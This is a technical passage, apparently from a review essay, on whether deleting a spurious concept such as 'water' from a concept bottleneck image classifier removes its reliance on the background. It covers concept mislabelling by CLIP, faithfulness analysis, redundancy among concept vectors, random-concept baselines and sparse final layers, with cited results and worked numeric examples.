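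In a bottleneck that computes each score separately, such as post-hoc CBM, filtering out "water" beforehand gives the same result as deleting it for all classes and refitting the final layer. The layer's weights are fitted without "water", so sufficiency is less of a concern than with a frozen layer. But the background still predicts the label in the training images, so any remaining concept that correlates with water can get a large weight. In PCBM-ReD, the selection step also favors concepts that help reconstruct the whole embedding, and the embedding of a duck on a lake presumably encodes the lake too. A phrase that passes the filter but helps reconstruct the lake therefore has an advantage in selection.

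The filter also has less information for deciding what is spurious than a user has after training. It uses the phrases and a description of the task, before any final-layer weights exist to show which concepts matter. It makes one decision about each concept for all classes, and it can account for the intended setting only if the prompt describes it. One of the eleven benchmarks that Gong and colleagues use consists of satellite photographs of different kinds of scene, where the thing to classify is what would be background in a bird photograph. A user who disagrees with a deletion can restore the old weight, but a concept that the filter rejected never appears in the list that the user inspects.

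Some of the remaining phrases are also debatable. One of the leading concepts for an image of a melanoma is a brownish-red patch with a white surrounding area. The white area could be a sign of the disease or just the patient's skin.

Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations from 1 to 5 on several points, including whether the explanation was causally related to the prediction. PCBM-ReD did better than a version without the scoring step, and better than concepts that a language model had written without access to the training images. The filter seems to produce lists that people find more sensible. But the volunteers were judging images, predictions and concept names, and a classifier with a sensible list can still use the background under other names. The benchmark accuracies don't rule this out, because Gong and colleagues measured them on the standard test splits, where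 a background that predicts the class in training probably predicts it in testing too.

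## Whether a concept neuron encodes the concept it is named after

A user who deletes "water" assumes that the "water" score tracks water. Training a language-generated bottleneck doesn't guarantee this, because nobody has labelled any image for water. CLIP's errors end up in the bottleneck whether a design uses CLIP's scores directly, as LaBo does, or fits neurons to them, as Label-free CBM does.

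### What training and filtering check

Suppose CLIP gives "water" a high score for every photograph of a duck, including ducks on lawns. In the Label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues, a neuron that responds to ducks then gets the best possible value of the training objective, and further training would turn a neuron that responds only to water into one that responds to ducks.

The filters don't detect this. Oikarinen and colleagues use the last one, with a cut-off of 0.45, to ensure that their concepts are "truthful", but it compares the neuron with CLIP, not with image labels. The duck neuron would therefore pass, and a neuron that truly encodes water might fail. The filter can detect a concept that the backbone's features can't express, because no linear map of those features will match CLIP's scores for that concept.

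Oikarinen and colleagues list incorrect concept activations among the four types of error they found in their ImageNet model. One example is the strainer with a high score for "a hat". They can't easily repair such errors because the network below the concept layer is mostly a black box. They say that their method works best where CLIP works well, and for specialised fields such as medicine they recommend human concept labels if these exist.

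### What human raters saw

Crowd workers compared the names with images in a separate study. For each of the 4,505 neurons in the ImageNet model, three workers saw the ten validation images with the highest scores and rated from 1 to 5 how well the concept's name described them. The average rating was 3.91. Of the ratings, 76.4% were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 13.5% were "disagree" or "strongly disagree".

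For comparison, workers also rated the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of the unmodified backbone. An automatic method had named these neurons, and their ratings averaged 3.65. Four authors then rated 100 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They were stricter than the crowd, averaging 3.66 for the bottleneck model and 3.30 for the backbone, but ranked the two models in the same order.

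This is good evidence that most names are not arbitrary, and it covers every neuron in a large model. But ten images are a tiny part of a validation set of 50,000, and a neuron is likely to match its name best on those ten, since the cubed training objective gives most weight to extreme images. The workers never saw images that contained the concept and scored low. They also couldn't tell which of several things that appear together a neuron encodes. If the top ten images for "water" all show ducks on lakes, a worker will agree with the name "water", and would have agreed with "duck" too. The important images for a deletion are those of ducks away from water and water without ducks.

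In a second task, workers chose which of two explanations for a prediction was more reasonable. About 65% preferred Label-free CBM's explanation to the standard network's, whether or not the standard network had a sparse final layer. An explanation can sound reasonable even if the scores behind it are wrong, so this result is weaker evidence about whether the names are right.

### CLIP scores with and without the concept

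Comparing images of the same class with and without a concept can show whether a score tracks the concept or the class that usually has it. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) did this for parts of objects in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. They used CUB, ImageNet with added part annotations, and MonumAI, a collection of monuments in different architectural styles whose concepts include arches and columns.

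Each test used a class, a concept strongly linked to it, and a second class that never has the concept. Three sets of images were sampled: the first class with the concept, the first class without it, and the second class. CLIP's score for the concept was averaged over each set, and the sampling was repeated ten times. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the images without the concept had the higher average.

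| Dataset | Linked class, concept present | Linked class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

CLIP failed on the birds half the time, as often as random scores would. Switching to a class without the concept lowers the CUB score by almost 3 points, but removing the concept from view within the class raises it by 0.03 when it should lower it, so the score mostly reflects the class. Kazmierczak and colleagues call it concept hallucination when CLIP wrongly indicates that a concept is present or absent, typically because of the context.

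The experiment probably makes CLIP look somewhat worse than it is. A part is often out of view because the photograph is a close-up of the rest of the object, and Kazmierczak and colleagues note that close-ups tend to raise the scores in the "absent" images. The concepts tested were also parts of objects, and CLIP may well detect water, which often fills half a photograph, more reliably than a tail.

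Kazmierczak and colleagues also tried to repair the scores. Most of a CLIP score can be written as a sum of contributions from each image patch and each attention head (a unit in CLIP's image encoder that combines information from different patches). They gave more weight to heads whose contributions overlapped with outlines of the concept, and discarded the rest as context. They evaluated the scores by AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. The repair raised the AUC from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB, which is still poor.

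A bottleneck built on the original scores correctly classified 65.05% of the birds, which came from 200 species, and one built on the repaired scores classified 64.90%, even though neither set of scores reliably indicated whether a part was visible.

### Concept accuracy and class accuracy

In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP's scores with human labels for concepts chosen by experts. They found that a model can classify well without detecting the concepts well. They used CUB, RIVAL (everyday objects) and AwA2 (animals), and then trained an extra layer on a small number of human concept labels to correct the scores.

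| Dataset | Number of concepts | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Class accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, corrected | Class accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 312 | 24.43% | 75.84% | 63.53% | 81.45% |
| RIVAL | 18 | 58.85% | 95.63% | 77.48% | 98.47% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 49.02% | 90.14% | 81.13% | 93.20% |

Selvaraj and colleagues found that, on CUB, CLIP tends to attribute a bird's main colour to its other parts. It would therefore give a vermilion flycatcher, which has a red body and black wings, too high a score for red wings. A user who deleted "red wings" from a CLIP-based model would mostly be deleting information about the colour of the body.

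The 24.43% figure should not be taken too literally, because it probably depends a good deal on the cut-off between "present" and "absent". Random guessing would agree with about half of any set of yes-or-no labels. Accuracy can also overstate how well a neuron encodes a concept. If a concept appears in 5% of the images, a neuron that always indicates "absent" is right 95% of the time.

For this reason, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured concepts by AUC instead. They gave every model the same expert-written concept names, so that a language model's poor choice of phrases couldn't explain the results. Besides LaBo and Label-free CBM, they tested VLG-CBM, which gets yes-or-no concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions. On CUB, Label-free CBM predicted species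 about as well as a bottleneck trained on human concept labels, with F1 scores (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.68 and 0.69, but its concept AUC was 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the other model. VLG-CBM was slightly worse than Label-free CBM at predicting species, with an F1 of 0.60, but much better at predicting concepts, with an AUC of 0.79.

An average AUC of 0.25 is strange because it would mean that the scores rank images backwards. Debole and colleagues may have computed a related measure with a lower chance level. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers. In that comparison, Label-free CBM scores far lower on concepts but about the same on species.

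### Which labelling errors a neuron learns

Bad labels don't always produce a bad neuron. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, worked out which errors do the damage. Let $f(x)$ be the backbone's features for image $x$, $\pi_\theta$ the layer that turns them into concept scores, and $c$ the true values of the concepts. They call the layer faithful if its parameters $\theta$ minimise the expected loss on the images of the task:

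$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c) \sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(f(x)), c)\big]$$

The standard is the best layer that the backbone's features allow. If the features contain little information about water, even a faithful "water" score will often be wrong.

In practice the true labels $c^*(x)$ are missing, so the layer learns from surrogate labels $\tilde{c}(x)$, such as those from CLIP. Would the layer that fits the surrogate labels best also fit the true ones best? For a linear layer with squared error or cross-entropy as its loss, the gradient on one image is the prediction error multiplied by the features, and the answer follows in three steps:

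1. Training ends when the gradient for the surrogate labels averages zero. With $\hat{c}(x)$ for the layer's predictions, this means $\mathbb{E}[(\hat{c}(x) - \tilde{c}(x)) \otimes f(x)] = 0$, where $\otimes$ multiplies every concept's error by every feature.
2. The gradient for the true labels is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[(\hat{c}(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes f(x)]$. If this is also zero, the layer is faithful.
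3. The error $\hat{c} - c^*$ is the sum of $\hat{c} - \tilde{c}$ and $\tilde{c} - c^*$. The first part contributes nothing, by step 1.

What remains is the error in the surrogate labels multiplied by the activations of the backbone:

$$\nabla J^*(\tilde{\theta}) \propto \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes f(x)\big]$$

Here $J^*$ is the expected loss on the true labels, and $\tilde{\theta}$ is the parameters learned from the surrogate labels. The expression is zero if the surrogate labels are correct. It is also zero if their errors are unrelated to the features, because positive and negative products then cancel.

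A hypothetical set of 100 photographs has 45 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 5 landbirds on water and 45 landbirds on land. One labeller gets "water" wrong on ten photographs at random. For both kinds of bird, the average label is then about 0.9 with water and 0.1 without, so a layer fitted to these labels still learns to detect water. A second labeller marks "water" for every waterbird and no landbird. This labeller is also wrong on ten photographs, but these labels depend only on the kind of bird. A bird classifier's backbone has features for the kind of bird, so the layer learns to detect that instead of water.

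Random flips don't make the gradient exactly zero, because errors can only lower the labels of photographs with water and raise the labels of those without. This squeezes the scores towards the middle, but they are still higher for photographs with water, and the final layer can compensate with larger weights.

The equation does not apply exactly to Label-free CBM, which uses cubed similarity instead of squared error or cross-entropy. Its neurons should still learn whichever of CLIP's errors the backbone's features can express.

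### Coloured shapes and a final layer that takes names literally

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the effect on Elements, a set of computer-drawn images in which every concept is known. Each test image shows one object, such as a red striped square, on a white background, and there are 36 classes. The backbone was a small network trained to recognise these objects in images containing several of them.

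Concept layers were trained on four kinds of labels: the true labels with 25% random errors, and labels from CLIP, DINOv3 (a newer image encoder, used in the same way as CLIP) and Grounding DINO. Each concept layer was then tested with two final layers in turn. One was learned from the concept scores in the usual way. The other, the oracle, applied the correct rule from true concepts to classes, so it works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

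| Source of concept labels | Accuracy on training labels | Accuracy on true concepts | Class accuracy, learned final layer | Class accuracy, oracle final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned final layer classifies almost perfectly in every row. It can use any score that helps separate the classes, whatever the score is named, and in the same paper even random projections of the features classified well. The oracle loses almost no accuracy with random errors, which leave 98% of the scores correct, but it classifies only 54% of the images correctly with CLIP's labels.

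The first column of numbers seems to measure agreement with the training labels, since the noisy-label neurons score 0.75 and even a perfect neuron would agree with only 75% of labels if a quarter of them were wrong. If so, the DINOv3 neurons agree with their labels more, at 0.85, but are far less accurate on the true concepts. That would be a problem for Label-free CBM's last filter, which also relies on agreement with the labeller.

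The Grounding DINO row combines 85% concept accuracy with an oracle accuracy barely above the 2.8% of random guessing. The likely explanation is again that most concepts are absent from most images. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that Grounding DINO had trouble detecting the concepts at all, and neurons that nearly always indicate "absent" are usually right but useless for telling a red square from a blue one. DINOv3 has low concept accuracy but an oracle accuracy of 78%, which suggests that its scores often rank the concepts correctly and only the cut-off is wrong. A wrong cut-off would matter little for a deletion, because the final layer uses the scores without one.

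Schmalwasser and colleagues propose choosing among imperfect labellers by measuring how strongly each one's errors correlate with the backbone's activations. The average correlations on Elements were 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO is therefore the preferred choice by this measure, even though it has by far the worst oracle accuracy. The correlation can show that errors are systematic, but these three values are too close together to determine which labeller does the most harm.

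Correct labels don't guarantee a faithful score either, if the labelled images differ too much from the task's images. This affects the version of post-hoc CBM that learns its concepts from labelled examples collected elsewhere. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concepts on images that looked very different from those in the Elements task, such as abstract patterns, the concept layer was 98% accurate on those training images but 77% on the task. The learned final layer still reached 100% accuracy, while the oracle reached 21%.

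### Are the shapes a fair test?

CLIP and Grounding DINO learned mostly from natural images, so coloured shapes on a white background may be an unfair test. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failures to this mismatch. They therefore repeated the correlation analysis on CUB, using the first 50 concepts and human labels. The errors of all three labellers again correlated significantly with the backbone's activations, while randomly flipping 40% of the labels produced no such pattern.

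So the errors are systematic on real birds too. But a neuron is unfaithful only if its errors are also large. Schmalwasser and colleagues don't give concept accuracies for CUB, which would show how large the errors are, and with thousands of photographs even a weak correlation can be statistically significant.

Debole and colleagues measured how closely labels match the known concepts on CUB and on Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated objects. Precision is the share of "present" labels that are right, and recall is the share of present concepts that the labeller finds. LLaVA is a model that answers questions about images.

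| Labeller | Shapes3d, precision | Shapes3d, recall | CUB, precision | CUB, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The objection is right for Grounding DINO. Its labels are poor on synthetic objects and very good on birds, so its 4% on Elements is weak evidence about a bird classifier. CLIP also does better on birds, but about half of its "present" labels are still wrong, so the Elements result remains a reasonable warning for bottlenecks that depend on CLIP.

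Even the good CUB results may slightly overstate how well a labeller recognises attributes in photographs. Debole and colleagues used 112 bird attributes, the same number as Koh and colleagues, who gave all birds of a species the same values by majority vote. If these are the same labels, a labeller can score well by associating attributes with species, without checking whether the wings, for example, are visible in the photograph.

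Debole and colleagues expect larger vision-language models to label more accurately, and their results show how much the choice of labeller matters. They say bottleneck designers usually avoid larger models because these require more compute.

### Deleting a misnamed concept

A misnamed concept can make a deletion useless or harmful. Suppose a bird classifier has two concepts, "water" and "webbed feet", each with a weight of 1. Let $W$ be 1 if there is water in the photograph and −1 if not, and let $B$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Suppose further that the two scores have each other's content, more or less:

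$$s_{\text{water}} = 0.2W + 0.8B, \qquad s_{\text{webbed feet}} = 0.7W + 0.3B$$

The "water" score mostly tracks waterbirds, and the "webbed feet" score mostly tracks the places where webbed feet occur. The classifier adds the two scores and predicts waterbird if the sum is positive.

| Photograph | Sum of both scores | After deleting "water" |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2.0 (right) | 1.0 (right) |
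| Waterbird on land | 0.2 (right) | −0.4 (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | −0.2 (right) | 0.4 (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | −2.0 (right) | −1.0 (right) |

Before the edit, the classifier gets all four kinds of photograph right, though two only narrowly. Afterward, its prediction depends entirely on whether the photograph shows water. The user has deleted most of the evidence about the bird and left most of the evidence about the background in a concept that nobody would think to delete.

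A neuron that tracks almost nothing does less damage but is easier to misread, because the sparse final layer will probably give it little or no weight. A user who sees a weight of zero on "water" may conclude that the classifier ignores the background, and a user who deletes the concept will see the predictions stay the same. In both cases, the classifier can still use the background through neurons named after other concepts.

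An average over a whole bottleneck doesn't show whether a particular concept is safe to delete. On Elements, for instance, Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but failed on other concepts. It is better to test the concept itself, on photographs that include waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. In the example, the average "water" score would be 1.0 for waterbirds on water, 0.6 for waterbirds on land, −0.6 for landbirds on water and −1.0 for landbirds on land. The score changes by 0.4 with the background and by 1.6 with the bird, so the name is wrong. Someone has to label the photographs for water, which is the kind of work these bottlenecks were designed to avoid, but labels are needed only for the concept that the user wants to delete.

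## Why the remaining concepts can reproduce a deleted one

Even if the "water" score does track water, deleting it removes only one measurement of the background. The classifier can recover the deleted information if the layer also contains "a lake", or if some less obvious combination of scores adds up to the same number. How much of this redundancy to expect depends largely on how many concepts a model has compared with the number of features in its backbone.

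### When the other scores determine the deleted one

In Label-free CBM, LaBo and post-hoc CBM, a concept score is a weighted sum of the backbone's features. Let $f(x)$ be the features of image $x$ and $v_c$ the vector of weights for concept $c$, so that $s_c(x) = v_c \cdot f(x)$. Standardising the scores only shifts and rescales them, and the final layer can compensate for both. Now suppose that the "water" vector lies in the span of the retained vectors, which means that it is a weighted sum of them:

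$$v_{\text{water}} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Multiplying both sides by $f(x)$ gives the same relation between the scores, for every possible image:

$$s_{\text{water}}(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, s_j(x)$$

A final layer without "water" can then produce exactly the same class scores as before if each remaining weight changes from $w_{y,j}$ to $w_{y,j} + \alpha_j w_{y,\text{water}}$.

A frozen final layer can't do this, because its remaining weights keep their old values. It becomes possible once someone refits the layer.

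With $d$ backbone features, at most $d$ concept vectors can be linearly independent. A layer with more concepts than features must therefore contain redundant concepts. The models of Oikarinen and colleagues and Yuksekgonul and colleagues fall on both sides of this limit:

| Model | Backbone features | Concepts | Concepts per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM, ImageNet | 2,048 | 4,505 | 2.20 |
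| Label-free CBM, Places365 | 2,048 | 2,202 | 1.08 |
| Label-free CBM, CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 824 | 0.80 |
| Label-free CBM, CUB | 512 | 211 | 0.41 |
| Post-hoc CBM, CUB | 512 | 112 | 0.22 |
| Post-hoc CBM, CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 170 | 0.17 |

The ImageNet model has 2,457 more concepts than features, so a user could delete "water" and two thousand others and still leave enough vectors to span the whole feature space. The Places365 model has only 154 more. These counts don't prove that any particular concept is redundant. "Water" would not be redundant if its vector had a component that none of the other vectors shared, but with 4,504 others in the ImageNet model, this is very unlikely. LaBo has an even larger surplus. At its default of 50 concepts per class, it would have 10,000 concepts for 200 bird species, while CLIP's embeddings have 512 to 1,024 dimensions, depending on the version.

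In a layer with fewer concepts than features, part of the "water" vector will usually lie outside the span of the other concept vectors, so the retained scores can't reproduce the "water" score exactly for every possible image. They may still come close on real photographs if those photographs vary little in the direction of the missing part.

One of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' classifiers separates benign from malignant skin lesions using just eight concepts, which are medical signs. If one is deleted, how well the other seven can reproduce it depends on how they correlate with it. Irregular streaks and atypical pigment networks both count towards malignancy in that model, so if they tend to occur together, one could partly replace the other. The model could not recover a deleted sign that occurs independently of the remaining seven.

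### The beak and the water

A small example shows what redundancy does to a deletion. Let $b$ be 1 for the beak of a waterbird and −1 for that of a landbird, and let $w$ be 1 for a background of water and −1 for land. The classifier has three concept scores, each a mixture of the two signals:

$$\text{hooked beak} = 0.9b + 0.4w$$
$$\text{seabird} = 0.6b + 0.8w$$
$$\text{water} = 0.1b + 1.0w$$

The classifier predicts waterbird if the class score is positive. The final weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, which makes the class score $0.85b + 1.6w$. The background $w$ therefore counts for almost twice as much as the beak $b$, so the classifier gets waterbirds on land wrong.

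Deleting "water" and freezing the rest leaves $0.75b + 0.6w$. The dependence on the background falls from 1.6 to 0.6, and a waterbird on land now scores 0.15, just enough to be classified correctly. The remaining 0.6 comes from the other two scores. Renormalising the weights would double both coefficients and leave their ratio unchanged.

If someone refits the layer, the whole background signal is available again:

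$$-1.25 \times \text{hooked beak} + 1.875 \times \text{seabird} = 1.0w$$

The beak signal cancels because −1.25 × 0.9 and 1.875 × 0.6 add up to zero. With weights of about −0.583 on "hooked beak" and 2.292 on "seabird", the layer reproduces the original class score exactly. A user who reads these weights will see no mention of water, only an unexpected negative weight on "hooked beak" for the waterbird class and a positive one on "seabird".

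| Final layer | "Hooked beak" | "Seabird" | "Water" | Class score | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | $0.85b + 1.6w$ | −0.75 (wrong) |
| "Water" deleted, rest frozen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $0.75b + 0.6w$ | 0.15 (right) |
| "Water" deleted, original score rebuilt | −0.583 | 2.292 | 0 | $0.85b + 1.6w$ | −0.75 (wrong) |
| "Water" deleted, all weight on "seabird" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | $1.2b + 1.6w$ | −0.4 (wrong) |
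| "Water" kept with a corrective weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 | $0.69b$ | 0.69 (right) |

Refitting can also produce a layer that isolates the beak from the same two scores, because 1.667 times "hooked beak" minus 0.833 times "seabird" equals $b$. The combination the layer learns depends on the training images. In most of them the background matches the bird, so both combinations classify them correctly.

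The last row of the table keeps "water" and does better than deletion, because the "water" score can cancel the background that has got into the beak score. "Hooked beak" minus 0.4 times "water" equals $0.86b$, which has no $w$ term. With the other weights frozen at 0.5, a weight of −0.6 on "water" cancels the background in both of the other scores. Statisticians call a variable used this way a suppressor. A user could estimate the −0.6 by comparing the class scores of similar birds on water and on land, but would need photographs with known backgrounds.

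Corrective weights also make a final layer harder to interpret. A negative weight on "water" for the waterbird class looks like a mistake, because water shouldn't make a bird less likely to be a waterbird. But a user who deleted it for that reason would raise the classifier's dependence on the background from zero to 0.6.

### Random vectors in place of concepts

If enough concept vectors can reproduce any other vector, their names shouldn't matter much for accuracy. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out what happens in the extreme case where the vectors are random. They take any linear function of the backbone's features, $w^\top z + b$, where $z$ is the feature vector, and ask how well a linear layer on top of $k$ random concept scores can approximate it. The expected squared error $E(k)$ satisfies

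$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{for } k < d$$

and is zero for $k \ge d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The intuition is that $k$ random vectors span a random $k$-dimensional part of the feature space, and on average this part contains a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. The rest is lost, and $\lambda_{\max}$ limits how much the lost part can vary from image to image.

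Srivastava and colleagues are interested in the case where the function is a class score, but it can equally be a deleted concept's score. A random layer as large as the CIFAR-100 model's would miss about 20% of the squared length of the "water" vector, and one as large as the CUB model's would miss about 59%. Real concept vectors probably miss less, because a bird classifier's other concepts describe birds and their surroundings and should have more in common with "water" than random directions do.

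Schmalwasser and colleagues compared random and named concepts on CIFAR-100, with a CLIP image encoder as the backbone. For the random concepts, they drew projections from a normal distribution, froze them and trained a classifier on the resulting scores. As they added random concepts, the scores reconstructed the backbone's features more accurately, and the classifier closed the gap in class accuracy with a model without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts, taken from Broden (a collection of images labelled with visual concepts), ConceptNet and GPT-3.5, did only marginally better than random projections of the same size.

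They give two reasons why fewer than $d$ random concepts can be enough. One uses the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that projecting a set of points onto enough random directions approximately preserves the distances between them. A version of the lemma covers points on a smooth surface of $m$ dimensions inside the feature space. It preserves distances up to a relative error $\epsilon$, with probability $1-p$, if the number of random concepts is

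$$K = \mathcal{O}\left(\frac{m \log(d V R\, \tau^{-1} \epsilon^{-1}) \log(p^{-1})}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where $V$, $R$ and $\tau$ describe the surface's volume, regularity and curvature. $K$ grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$. Studies of trained networks suggest that $m$ is often much smaller than $d$, in which case a modest number of random scores preserves the arrangement of the images. Preserved distances don't guarantee that a linear layer can read out the features, however. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that the classifier may have to be a nonlinear network, and the bottlenecks discussed here have linear final layers.

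Their other argument does work for a linear layer, but it needs a stronger assumption, namely that the features lie in a flat $m$-dimensional subspace:

1. Every feature vector is then $f(x) = Uz$, where $U$ has $m$ orthonormal columns and $z$ has just $m$ entries.
2. The scores of $K$ random concepts are $c = PUz$, where the rows of $P$ are the concept vectors. If $K \ge m$, the columns of $PU$ are linearly independent with probability 1.
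3. The pseudoinverse of $PU$, written $(PU)^\dagger$, therefore recovers $z$ from the scores, and $U(PU)^\dagger c$ equals the original features.
4. Applying the original classifier's weights $W_g$ to these features gives the original predictions.

The final layer in this construction is the matrix $W_g U (PU)^\dagger$. Deleting the concept "water" removes its row from $P$. The argument still holds as long as the columns of $PU$ remain linearly independent, and named concept vectors can meet that condition just as random ones do. If bird photographs occupied only 150 (an arbitrary figure) of the 512 feature dimensions, the 210 concepts left after deleting one from the CUB model could be enough for exact recovery. Real features presumably don't lie exactly in such a subspace, so the recovery would be approximate.

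An earlier, often-mentioned result with random words is weaker evidence about bottlenecks. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined a method that improves CLIP's classifications by adding GPT-3's descriptions to class names, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". The paper's own version, WaffleCLIP, kept the class names but replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m". Averaged over eight datasets, plain CLIP classified 57.34% of images correctly, compared with 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text.

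The gain seems to come mostly from averaging over many prompts. But every prompt in WaffleCLIP still contained the class name, which Label-free CBM and LaBo filter out. When a classifier compares an image with "waffle, which has foot loud", the last two words can have little effect on the score. A bottleneck built from random words has no class name, so it depends on the linear algebra above.

### How far a sparse final layer limits recovery

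The constructions so far let the final layer use every concept with any weight, whereas the final layers in practice are mostly sparse. To measure sparsity in the same way for all models, Srivastava and colleagues defined the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{\lVert W_F \rVert_0}{C}$$

Here $\lVert W_F \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero weights in the whole final layer and $C$ the number of classes. A layer with an NEC of 5 can't use hundreds of scores to rebuild the backbone's features, so random concepts should do much worse. In most of Srivastava and colleagues' experiments they did:

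| Dataset | Backbone | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

These accuracies are for an NEC of 5. Label-free CBM normally uses 25 to 35 weights per class, and random concepts are more competitive at that range. The random layer on the ResNet-50 backbone averaged 61.97% on ImageNet over six NEC levels from 5 to 30, compared with 67.92% for Label-free CBM.

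The last row of the table is an exception. With a backbone trained on the same 200 bird species, 512 random concepts beat Label-free CBM by more than 15 points, even though the classifier could use only five of them per species on average. The backbone's features probably separate the species so well that a few random directions are enough to distinguish them, which would make sparsity a much weaker obstacle.

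Showing only the largest weights is no substitute for a sparse layer. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class in models trained on CUB, 49.21% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81.40% of LaBo's changed. Together, the many small weights evidently have a large effect on predictions, so a user who deletes "water" after looking at the top five concepts may leave much of the background's influence in the remaining concepts.

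Sparsity also fails when the concept labels already contain the class. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) noticed that VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. A concept assigned to one species is therefore never labelled "present" in another, and a neuron that learns these labels learns something close to the species itself. When they tested this on CUB by replacing the concepts with random words, VLG-CBM still came close to the accuracy of the unrestricted backbone, using only one or two concepts per prediction. When they labelled every concept on all images, accuracy dropped sharply for both random and real concepts, and real concepts did only slightly better than random ones in the sparsest models. VLG-CBM's lead on CUB in the table is therefore poor evidence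 that its scores measure the named concepts.

With two classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most ten concepts in the whole model, which may be too few to cover everything that a waterbird can look like. De Santis and colleagues instead count concepts per image, using the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, they rank the concepts by the absolute value of score times weight and find how many of them make up 95% of the total. They then average this number over images and classes. A model can then have a large vocabulary and still explain each prediction with a few concepts, but a large vocabulary also contains more possible substitutes for whatever the user deletes.

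A limit on the number of weights mainly blocks recoveries that need many concepts. In the beak example, rebuilding the original class score takes two weights with a combined size of 2.875, compared with 2.0 in the original layer, so a penalty on large weights discourages it. But a single weight of 2.0 on "seabird" restores the full dependence on the background and incurs no larger a penalty than the original layer.

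The penalty may even favour this solution. When bird and background agree, as they do in most training photographs, each unit of weight adds 1.4 to the class score if it is on "seabird" and 1.3 if it is on "hooked beak". "Seabird" therefore separates these photographs with a slightly smaller penalty, but it gives a waterbird on land a score of −0.2, while "hooked beak" gives it 0.5.

### Near-synonyms, mixtures and a path around the bottleneck

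Deleted information can persist in three ways, which call for different remedies. The simplest is through a near-synonym, such as "a lake" when the user has deleted "the sea". Label-free CBM's duplicate filter removes many of these. Without the filter, an ImageNet list would have had 6,515 concepts instead of 4,380.

The filter compares phrases, though, so it misses differently worded phrases that describe much the same thing. Oikarinen and colleagues' plots of the weights in their Places365 model include both "a toilet" and "a room containing a toilet", and both "a sink" and "a room with a sink". Deleting "a toilet" would leave "a room containing a toilet", which is present in nearly the same photographs. Concepts whose names have little in common can also have nearly interchangeable scores, as "a surfboard" and "waves" might in a dataset of sports.

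A near-synonym can be hard to spot before the deletion. If two concepts have almost identical scores, a penalty on absolute weights tends to put the weight on one and leave the other at zero. A user who sees that "a lake" has no weight would conclude that the model doesn't use it. That conclusion is correct if the final layer is frozen, but refitting the layer can move the weight from "the sea" to "a lake" with almost no increase in training loss. The obvious remedy is to delete all the related concepts, provided the user can find them. Correlations between the scores would be a better guide than the names.

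Mixtures are harder to find because no single concept in them needs to resemble the deleted one. In the beak example, neither "hooked beak" nor "seabird" suggests water by name, and the background can be recovered only because the two scores contain it in different proportions. The $0.4w$ in "hooked beak" could be leakage, which is information in a concept's score that the concept's true value would not supply.

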